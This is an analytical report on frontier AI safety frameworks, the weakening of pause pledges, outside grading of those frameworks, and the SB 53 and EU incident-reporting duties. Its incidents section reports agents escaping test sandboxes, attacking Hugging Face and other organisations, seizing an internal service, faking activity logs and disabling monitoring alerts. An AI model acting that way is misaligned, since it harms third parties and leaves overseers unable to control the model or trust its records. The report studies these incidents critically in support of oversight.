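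These documents record what companies say they do, which can differ from what they actually do. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent safety tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk minimal. Outsiders know about these lapses only because the company reported them.

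### Frameworks written before the duties

The idea of a frontier safety policy comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the proposal to 2023 and counts twelve developers that have since published such a policy. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates its first version to 17 May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies voluntarily pledged to write frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks, although no law required them to at the time.

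The early frameworks relied on conditional promises. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. If those safeguards weren't ready, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

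OpenAI's framework works similarly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported in late 2025 that a "High" rating required security controls and safeguards against misuse and misalignment, and that a "Critical" rating required OpenAI to halt development.

Companies had begun to loosen these promises before the laws applied. In the second version of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a broader argument that a model was still far from a dangerous threshold. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. A model able to copy itself and adapt without human help would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, only more tests and faster preparation. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, Anthropic widened the group of malicious insiders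 that its security did not have to stop.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the main risks in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* reports that critics cited this change. The fairest baseline for judging the laws is therefore what the companies promised in mid-2025, not in 2023.

### What the newer documents added

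OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers the same four risks that the EU's Code of Practice lists for every signatory to assess, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. METR (2025) covered the same four in a sample framework it wrote to match the Code. OpenAI's definition of severe harm uses the same casualty and damage figures as California's SB 53.

The clearest addition is harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort people's behaviour on a large scale, for example by interfering in an election. Google DeepMind added an exploratory threshold for it in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). OpenAI's new document restored a risk that the company had dropped a year earlier. Anthropic didn't list manipulation among the risks when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025.

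OpenAI hasn't yet settled on a way to measure manipulation. Its framework has a table of three tiers for each of the other three risks, but only a paragraph on manipulation, which describes the approach as exploratory. OpenAI can therefore leave a manipulation tier out of a system card without breaking this framework, which weakens one part of the Midas Project's complaint about its recent releases. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release may be a better defence than testing it beforehand. That is plausible for influence campaigns, which show up as patterns across many accounts, but monitoring can't help the company decide whether to release the model.

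Much of the rest restates earlier policy. OpenAI's top two tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons closely follow the High and Critical levels of its Preparedness Framework. For instance, a model reaches the second tier for weapons if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the new document applies relevant parts of the older framework to specific regulatory obligations. Anthropic said much of its compliance framework evolved from practices it had followed for years.

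Loss of control falls between the two. Anthropic's early policy already dealt with models that could act on their own, but the newer documents cover deception in more depth. A model reaches OpenAI's second tier if it can reliably avoid detection by many kinds of test, including checks on its written reasoning. It reaches the third if monitoring can't rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI still calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about AI improving itself.

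The companies' promises about the risks of internal use, which SB 53 also covers, are narrow. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards for "high-risk internal deployment" when a model could greatly speed up AI research or might be misaligned. It requires safeguards against misuse only for models that people outside the company can use. An employee could also misuse an internal model, although the framework does require security measures to protect the model's weights.

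OpenAI's framework also outlines a plan for responding to safety incidents. Staff look for incidents through automated monitoring, employee reports, user complaints and the press. They judge how serious each one is, investigate its cause, and check whether a law requires the company to report it. The full plan is internal and the outline gives no deadlines of its own, so outsiders can't tell how quickly or how well the procedure works.

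OpenAI's public document doesn't contain the forecast of risk tiers that the Code requires. For EU purposes, this document only summarizes a longer, confidential framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office, so the forecast may be in that framework.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind revised its framework again in April 2026. The two main changes both made it stricter, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The company introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", which require it to assess and reduce some risks before they become severe. It also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups.

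The same revision weakened the rule at the centre of the dispute over Deep Think. A material increase in performance used to be enough to require a new risk assessment. Now an assessment is required only if Google DeepMind also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

The extra condition is sensible in principle, because a model can become much better at mathematics without becoming more dangerous. But the company now judges whether the model has become more dangerous before it has done the full assessment, and a watchdog can no longer tell from a jump in published test scores that an assessment was due. The wording is close to OpenAI's rule for updating its model reports under the EU Code, so Google DeepMind may have taken it from there.

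In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside experts graded nine AI companies, including Meta and xAI. They credited Meta's recent framework with strong analysis of how the company's models might cause harm and with new provisions on loss of control. But they found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate, and criticized Meta for keeping its thresholds secret and giving its board no power over releases. xAI's recent framework had some useful thresholds, but the reviewers considered xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company named nobody with the authority to act on them.

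### Binding and voluntary documents

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the document that California can enforce. In the introduction, OpenAI calls it the company's "Frontier AI Framework" under the state's law, so it is wrong to describe it as a voluntary governance structure. The older Preparedness Framework remains in use, and OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices. A court might have to decide whether that statement makes the Preparedness Framework binding as well.

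OpenAI's legal framework applies only to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend mainly on training compute, while its Preparedness Framework applies regardless of compute. If OpenAI trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and rated it High for biological risk, the model would be above the European threshold but below California's. In California, OpenAI's promise to add safeguards would then come only from the Preparedness Framework, and the Attorney General would struggle to treat breaking that promise as a violation of SB 53.

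Anthropic has separated its voluntary policy from its compliance documents more sharply. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the term's ordinary sense and leaves SB 53's definition to separate compliance documents. SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing and explaining changes doesn't apply to the voluntary policy, but Anthropic chooses to do both.

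Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic welcomed it, partly because companies would no longer be able to abandon their safety commitments "quietly". Two months later, Anthropic openly gave up its best-known commitment, which it was free to do because the pledge was in its voluntary policy.

One argument for keeping two documents is that a company that risks a penalty for every broken promise will make fewer promises, while a voluntary policy gives it room to be more ambitious. Anthropic's policy now commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they think this information is broadly similar to what SB 53 and the EU Code require companies to send to officials. Those submissions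 are mostly confidential, so Anthropic's voluntary policy gives the public more of this information than the law does.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the third version of its policy on 24 February 2026. It had previously described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund note that this language is gone. Anthropic now promises to delay development or release in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

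In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as necessary until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has adequate safeguards, and it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies if some competitors are careful and others are not, which seems the most likely case.

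Anthropic also dropped some narrower commitments. It had planned to protect its most advanced future models against theft by foreign governments, but now only recommends this standard for the industry as a whole. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons and a reference to cyber operations from its voluntary policy without explaining why, though the compliance framework it wrote for SB 53 covers all three.

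The new policy also dropped a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. The old policy required a detailed argument about safety once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this point, but wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to be confident. Two weeks later, the new policy kept only the higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though the old policy hadn't yet required one.

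Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that one developer can't control the overall risk. It argued that if it paused while less careful competitors continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post published the same day. Thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial hadn't settled the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Finally, no single company could achieve some of the security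 it might need. The research organisation RAND considers its own highest security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Critics did not think these reasons justified the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they could now cite its example to justify weakening their own.

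Williams and Freund take a position between the two. They think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a clear promise would have attracted public scrutiny. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old policy had always contained an exception, which in 2023 applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund would prefer an honest policy to a pledge that the company would not keep.

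The exception makes the change smaller than the headlines suggested, but the burden of justification has still shifted. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards, had to invoke the exception to lower them, and promised to press the US government to act. Under the new one, it starts from its existing safeguards and promises stricter ones only if its competitors adopt them or it is clearly ahead. Because Anthropic withdrew the pledge before competition forced it to choose, nobody will learn whether it would have paused.

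Williams and Freund also argued that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. Anthropic (2026) has since done more, proposing in June that frontier developers be required to show how they have reduced a defined set of catastrophic risks and to answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results. Coverage would depend mainly on a model's capabilities, with additional thresholds for the company's revenue and spending.

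Later revisions have restored a little of the outside scrutiny. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this adds no commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

### Promises that depend on competitors

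Anthropic has made its promises conditional, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause. One reviewer said that OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

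Under its April 2026 text, for example, Google DeepMind may consider which other models are publicly available when it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. If a similar model with few safeguards is already on the market, a new one probably adds little risk, because a criminal could use the existing one. This reasoning is correct for a single release. But if every company reasons this way, each can point to the others, and the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

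OpenAI's legal framework has a firmer rule that the company will not deploy a model without further safeguards if it judges that the remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, but California can enforce the framework. The Attorney General would have a clear case if internal records showed that executives had released a model they considered unacceptably risky. The rule covers releases but doesn't commit OpenAI to stop training.

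### How outside reviewers graded the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its Summer 2026 index up to 3 June, mostly from public documents but also from survey answers by five of the nine companies. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Seven independent experts in AI and governance reviewed the evidence. Each graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as zero.

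| Company | Published a framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | C- | 1.32 |
| xAI | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | No | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | F | 0.33 |

Reviewers who graded public documents gave Mistral an F, but the company could have met its commitments under the EU Code without publishing anything for them to grade. It signed the Code's safety chapter, so it should have given the AI Office a framework, but signatories don't always have to publish even a summary.

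The reviewers found the same weaknesses in most of the published frameworks. Few thresholds were quantitative, so outsiders couldn't tell what evidence would lead a company to add safeguards. Independent audits were also rare, and Google DeepMind had no audit mechanism. OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic did better because it promised a yearly outside review of whether it follows its policy, although that review covers procedures and not whether its models are safe.

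A SaferAI study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), reached similar conclusions shortly before SB 53 took effect. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The study looked for specific commitments in the text and did not test whether the companies kept them.

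The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. Comparing AI companies with each other is more useful. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51 percent, nearly three times the median. The gap was largest for governance, which includes audits and deciding who makes final decisions. The best practices together would score 75 percent in that category, while the median was 20 percent. For analysing risks and setting thresholds, the best practices together would score only 28 percent.

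Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, but that methods for analysing AI risks may still need to be invented. If so, the two complaints in the Future of Life Institute's index deserve different weight. Anthropic's trouble with biological tests shows why a company might struggle in good faith to set a numerical threshold. The lack of an independent audit, or of a named executive responsible for risk, is much harder to excuse. In the SaferAI study, only Anthropic documented a role similar to that executive's, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

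The two assessments are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and some of SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. Neither assessment measures legal compliance. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to the relevant parts of the EU Code and the three state laws, but only as background. A framework can therefore get a poor grade and still satisfy SB 53, which sets no minimum standard for what a framework contains.

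Stelling and colleagues also criticised companies for phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to establish whether a company has kept its commitments. Five months later, OpenAI used similar language in the framework it wrote for the laws. Under the framework, OpenAI assigns risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and "may" ask outside experts for advice, so it could release a model without consulting them and still follow the framework. Its administrative commitments are easier to check. OpenAI must assess the framework at least once a year, consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and publish material changes to the framework within 30 days.

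## The 2026 agent incidents as a test of the reporting duties

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data. An agent is a model that can use software tools to carry out a task over many steps by itself. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. OpenAI did send incident reports to the European Commission, but most of what the public knows comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI's own publications and outside investigators.

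### Three cases and their dates

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it ran them in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents got onto the internet on 8 July and searched for material that would help them pass the test. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

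Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its test, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

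OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a shared internal service to exchange messages, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to similar activity, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI shut down the service after finding that agents had taken control of it. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were online again a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

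Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* attributes the breaches to a configuration error that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests date back to April.

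California alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The article gives no date for OpenAI's discovery of the access or for any notice to the Australian government.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to an authority | Public disclosure |
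|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | European Commission, before OpenAI's announcement; others undated | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Not established | European Commission, before the announcement | 30 July |
| OpenAI and Australian government websites | June, according to California | Not established | Not established | In California's complaint of 16 November; any earlier date not established |

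Commission officials have said both companies informed them before the incidents became public. For OpenAI this must mean before its own announcement, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published on 21 July, so it probably told the Commission within about a day. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson also told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the reported remark doesn't name the authorities or give a date.

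### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

The table compares the break-in with SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident, the AI Act's Article 3 definition of a serious incident, and one category from the Code of Practice.

| Source of the duty | Reportable event | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | Not met; no known injury |
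| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Not met; no known harm on this scale |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Not met; OpenAI lost control, but no known injury |
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, under further conditions | Disputed |
| AI Act | Death or serious harm to a person's health | Not met; none known |
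| AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not met |
| AI Act | Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possible, if the agents obtained personal data |
| AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable; no public figure for the damage |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Probably met |

All four of California's categories concern frontier models, so a model must also have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. No public estimate of training compute is known for either model involved. OpenAI says only that the research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

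If the models were large enough to be covered, whether SB 53 required a report depends on its deception category. That category covers deception that occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubt that the case met all of these conditions.

On deception, Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the agents might just have used every available means to solve their task, and noted that nobody had yet reported whether the agents tried to hide what they did. A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). But in August, METR investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports. Faking a log is a fairly clear way of deceiving whoever monitors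 it, whatever the purpose of the attack.

Arnold and Llerena's narrow reading of the exception for evaluations fits the text better than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on assigned targets and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. An April test of Anthropic's Mythos model is a better example of what the exception covers. A researcher challenged an early version of the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message, and it did. Even in that test, the model went on to reach the wider internet, which may have been more than the researcher asked for.

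The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether this incident met it. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that this attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries. But SB 53 counts a large cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk, and about 700 agents had carried out a smaller one that nobody had asked for. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

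Cal OES decided that the hack did not have to be reported. Its deputy director Jonathan Snow told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke sixteen days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. Cal OES is not known to have reconsidered after the evidence about the logs came out.

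OpenAI is more likely to have had a duty to report under EU law, mainly because it signed the Code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from 20 July, its report would have been due by 25 July. The Act's own definition is less certain to apply, since it depends on how much damage the agents did and what data they obtained. OpenAI has confirmed that the agents reached some private data on Hugging Face.

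Some lawyers have also objected that the Act covers only models on the market. The research model, which carried out most of the attack, was never for sale. But OpenAI sells a version of GPT-5.6, and agents running that model also executed code on Hugging Face's servers. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 than over the research model.

### Incidents that were not reportable and incidents that went unreported

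If Cal OES is right, OpenAI broke no California reporting duty when it sent the agency nothing about Hugging Face. The gap is in the law's definition, so the lack of a report is not evidence of whether OpenAI was willing to comply. Mission Local also reports that SB 53 did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

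A much larger number became public in November. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This is OpenAI's own count, and the incidents were not necessarily attacks on other companies. SB 53 requires a report of a loss of control only if it causes death or injury or the event fits another reportable category, so OpenAI may not have had to report any of them to Cal OES.

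A better candidate for a reportable incident came to light in early October. OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Because the agents were in internal use, the exception for evaluations would probably not apply. The state would still have to show deception and a materially greater catastrophic risk. The public does not know whether OpenAI sent Cal OES a report, and Cal OES can keep any such report secret. No documented case from 2026 therefore shows a company withholding a report that SB 53 clearly required.

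Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that when SB 53 passed, no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for requiring an incident report.

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often agents escape, because they became known when a victim noticed, a journalist investigated or a company chose to publish. KQED rightly warned in July that silence from other developers didn't mean they had nothing to disclose. But one case is enough to judge a definition. Hundreds of agents attacked another company without being instructed to, and the officials responsible for the law concluded that it didn't require a report. The cases can't show whether companies would obey a wider duty, or whether officials would have done anything useful with the reports.

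### How the facts came out

Hugging Face's disclosure was the first public account of the attack, and its exchange with OpenAI helped identify the source. California's reporting portal is open to the public, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack there. In the EU, it would have had more trouble finding a channel. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover complaints about model providers' duties, and a separate channel is open only to companies that build on a provider's model.

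OpenAI published much more than SB 53 would have required. Its technical report is 37 pages, while a statutory report can be little more than a date and a short statement. The report answers several questions Arnold and Llerena listed in July, such as how OpenAI detected the breach, which safeguards it had switched off and whether similar events had happened before. OpenAI calls it a report on technical lessons and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so the report is less informative about why staff let the tests go on.

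At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, wrote a 91-page analysis of how the agents had worked together. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. They also agreed to cover only a limited period, which was 7 to 13 July according to Fortune (2026) but began on 26 June according to Mission Local. Both versions exclude the warnings in May. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the researchers had done a good job but that their report hardly dealt with "OpenAI's organizational failures".

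Voluntary access let outsiders learn about the falsified logs and the size of the attack, which no statutory report had revealed, but the company under investigation set the terms of that access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

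Officials had more success when they could demand answers. Mission Local reports that members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little result. Fifteen states also called for transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), which wrongly describes the experimental model as one OpenAI had released. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in October. His office learned from OpenAI of the 80 losses of control, though it is unclear whether OpenAI disclosed that figure in response to the subpoena.

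Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about its safety practices and of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

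California's first major lawsuit over an AI agent's attack relies mainly on laws that don't depend on training compute. IBTimes UK lists two claims, one under the state's general unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. The state is seeking up to $2,500 for each violation, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million, but it is also asking the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order changes in how OpenAI operates. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so the state might still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

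### Who chose the pauses

OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After an agent got past network controls during a training run on 20 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In late August Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

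No regulator is known to have ordered any of these pauses. The Commission has had the power to restrict a model since 2 August but has not used it, and California has no such power. The one known federal order that took models offline in 2026, the export-control directive to Anthropic, came in June, before the July disclosures. The companies chose what to stop and for how long, but they did so under heavy public and political pressure. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which the public has no way to check.

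### California's order and recommendations

In an executive order on 18 September, Governor Newsom gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a wider reporting duty covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. He also asked how the state could require outside evaluators, independent checks of companies' safety frameworks, and a means of shutting models down.

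Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047, his bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He was running for Congress and had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible as far as reporting is concerned. A law could cover such a case by using the broader definition in New York's June 2025 bill, which didn't require anyone to have been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the break-in showed an increased risk of critical harm. Any claim that audits under SB 1047 would have prevented the attack is much more speculative.

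The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it as outside experts. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists the report's main proposals. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical ones. Whistleblower protection would extend to former employees and to contractors, whom the legislature had removed from SB 53. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

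The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' involvement in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it, so the state would have learned nothing sooner under a 48-hour limit counted from that discovery. But on 5 July OpenAI already knew that agents had taken over one of its internal services. If that had been a reportable incident, the 48-hour limit would have expired on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under California's current 15-day limit, the report could have arrived as late as 20 July, a week after the attack ended. An early report would have helped only if someone at Cal OES had understood it and been able to act within days.

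Arnold and Llerena also want a wider definition, but they would allow more time for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that staff can deal with the problem first. Where speed matters, they suggest a simple notice followed by a full report. They would require a report when an event reveals something unexpected, such as an advanced cyber capability or a security failure, and let an agency refine the categories as officials learn more. That seems better than asking a developer to prove deception before it reports, since proving it may take the investigation that the report is supposed to start. However, officials would receive many more reports, most about minor events, and would need people who can sort them.

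The state would also gain the power to shut a model down. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate and update its guidance.

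Independent organisations licensed by the state would test models throughout training and use, and give regulators their unredacted findings. The report also suggests that officials might assign the evaluators, which would address the pressure Saurous described. California took a step in this direction in 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on AI assessors that had not become law a year earlier (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). But neither law requires an AI company to use an auditor.

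The recommendations have no legal force. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. So far, no known bill would widen SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Wiener won election to Congress and has promised to propose AI safety legislation there.

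## Did the legal duties cause the changes?

The laws led companies to write documents and answer officials' questions, which they would otherwise have had little reason to do. It is much harder to show that the laws changed how any company trains, tests or releases its models.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

There are few companies to compare. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that SB 53 covered about five to eight, and the European Commission sent its safety questions to about ten. Several laws also apply to the same companies. California's duties began five months after the EU's, and both governments ask for a safety framework. Anthropic wrote a single document for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. When a company covered by several laws changes a practice, outsiders can't tell which law prompted the change.

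The ideal test would compare covered companies with similar companies that no law covered. But Brookings thinks companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states, so a developer's conduct outside California is not a useful comparison. Companies also know in advance when a duty begins and can change before then, and most had already made voluntary pledges. Deterrence is even harder to observe, because a company that keeps a promise for fear of a penalty looks the same from the outside as one that would have kept it anyway.

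### Frameworks before and after 1 January 2026

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the best before-and-after data. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public safety frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the developers. Zhu counted a material change as silent if a reader could not have learned of it from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post.

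Anthropic had predicted that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". If so, the share of material changes made silently should have fallen after the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It was 60 percent in three revisions before that date and 67 percent in five later ones. Under a looser measure, which counts a change as disclosed if the company at least named the kind of commitment affected, the silent share rose from 23 to 35 percent, based on Zhu's counts.

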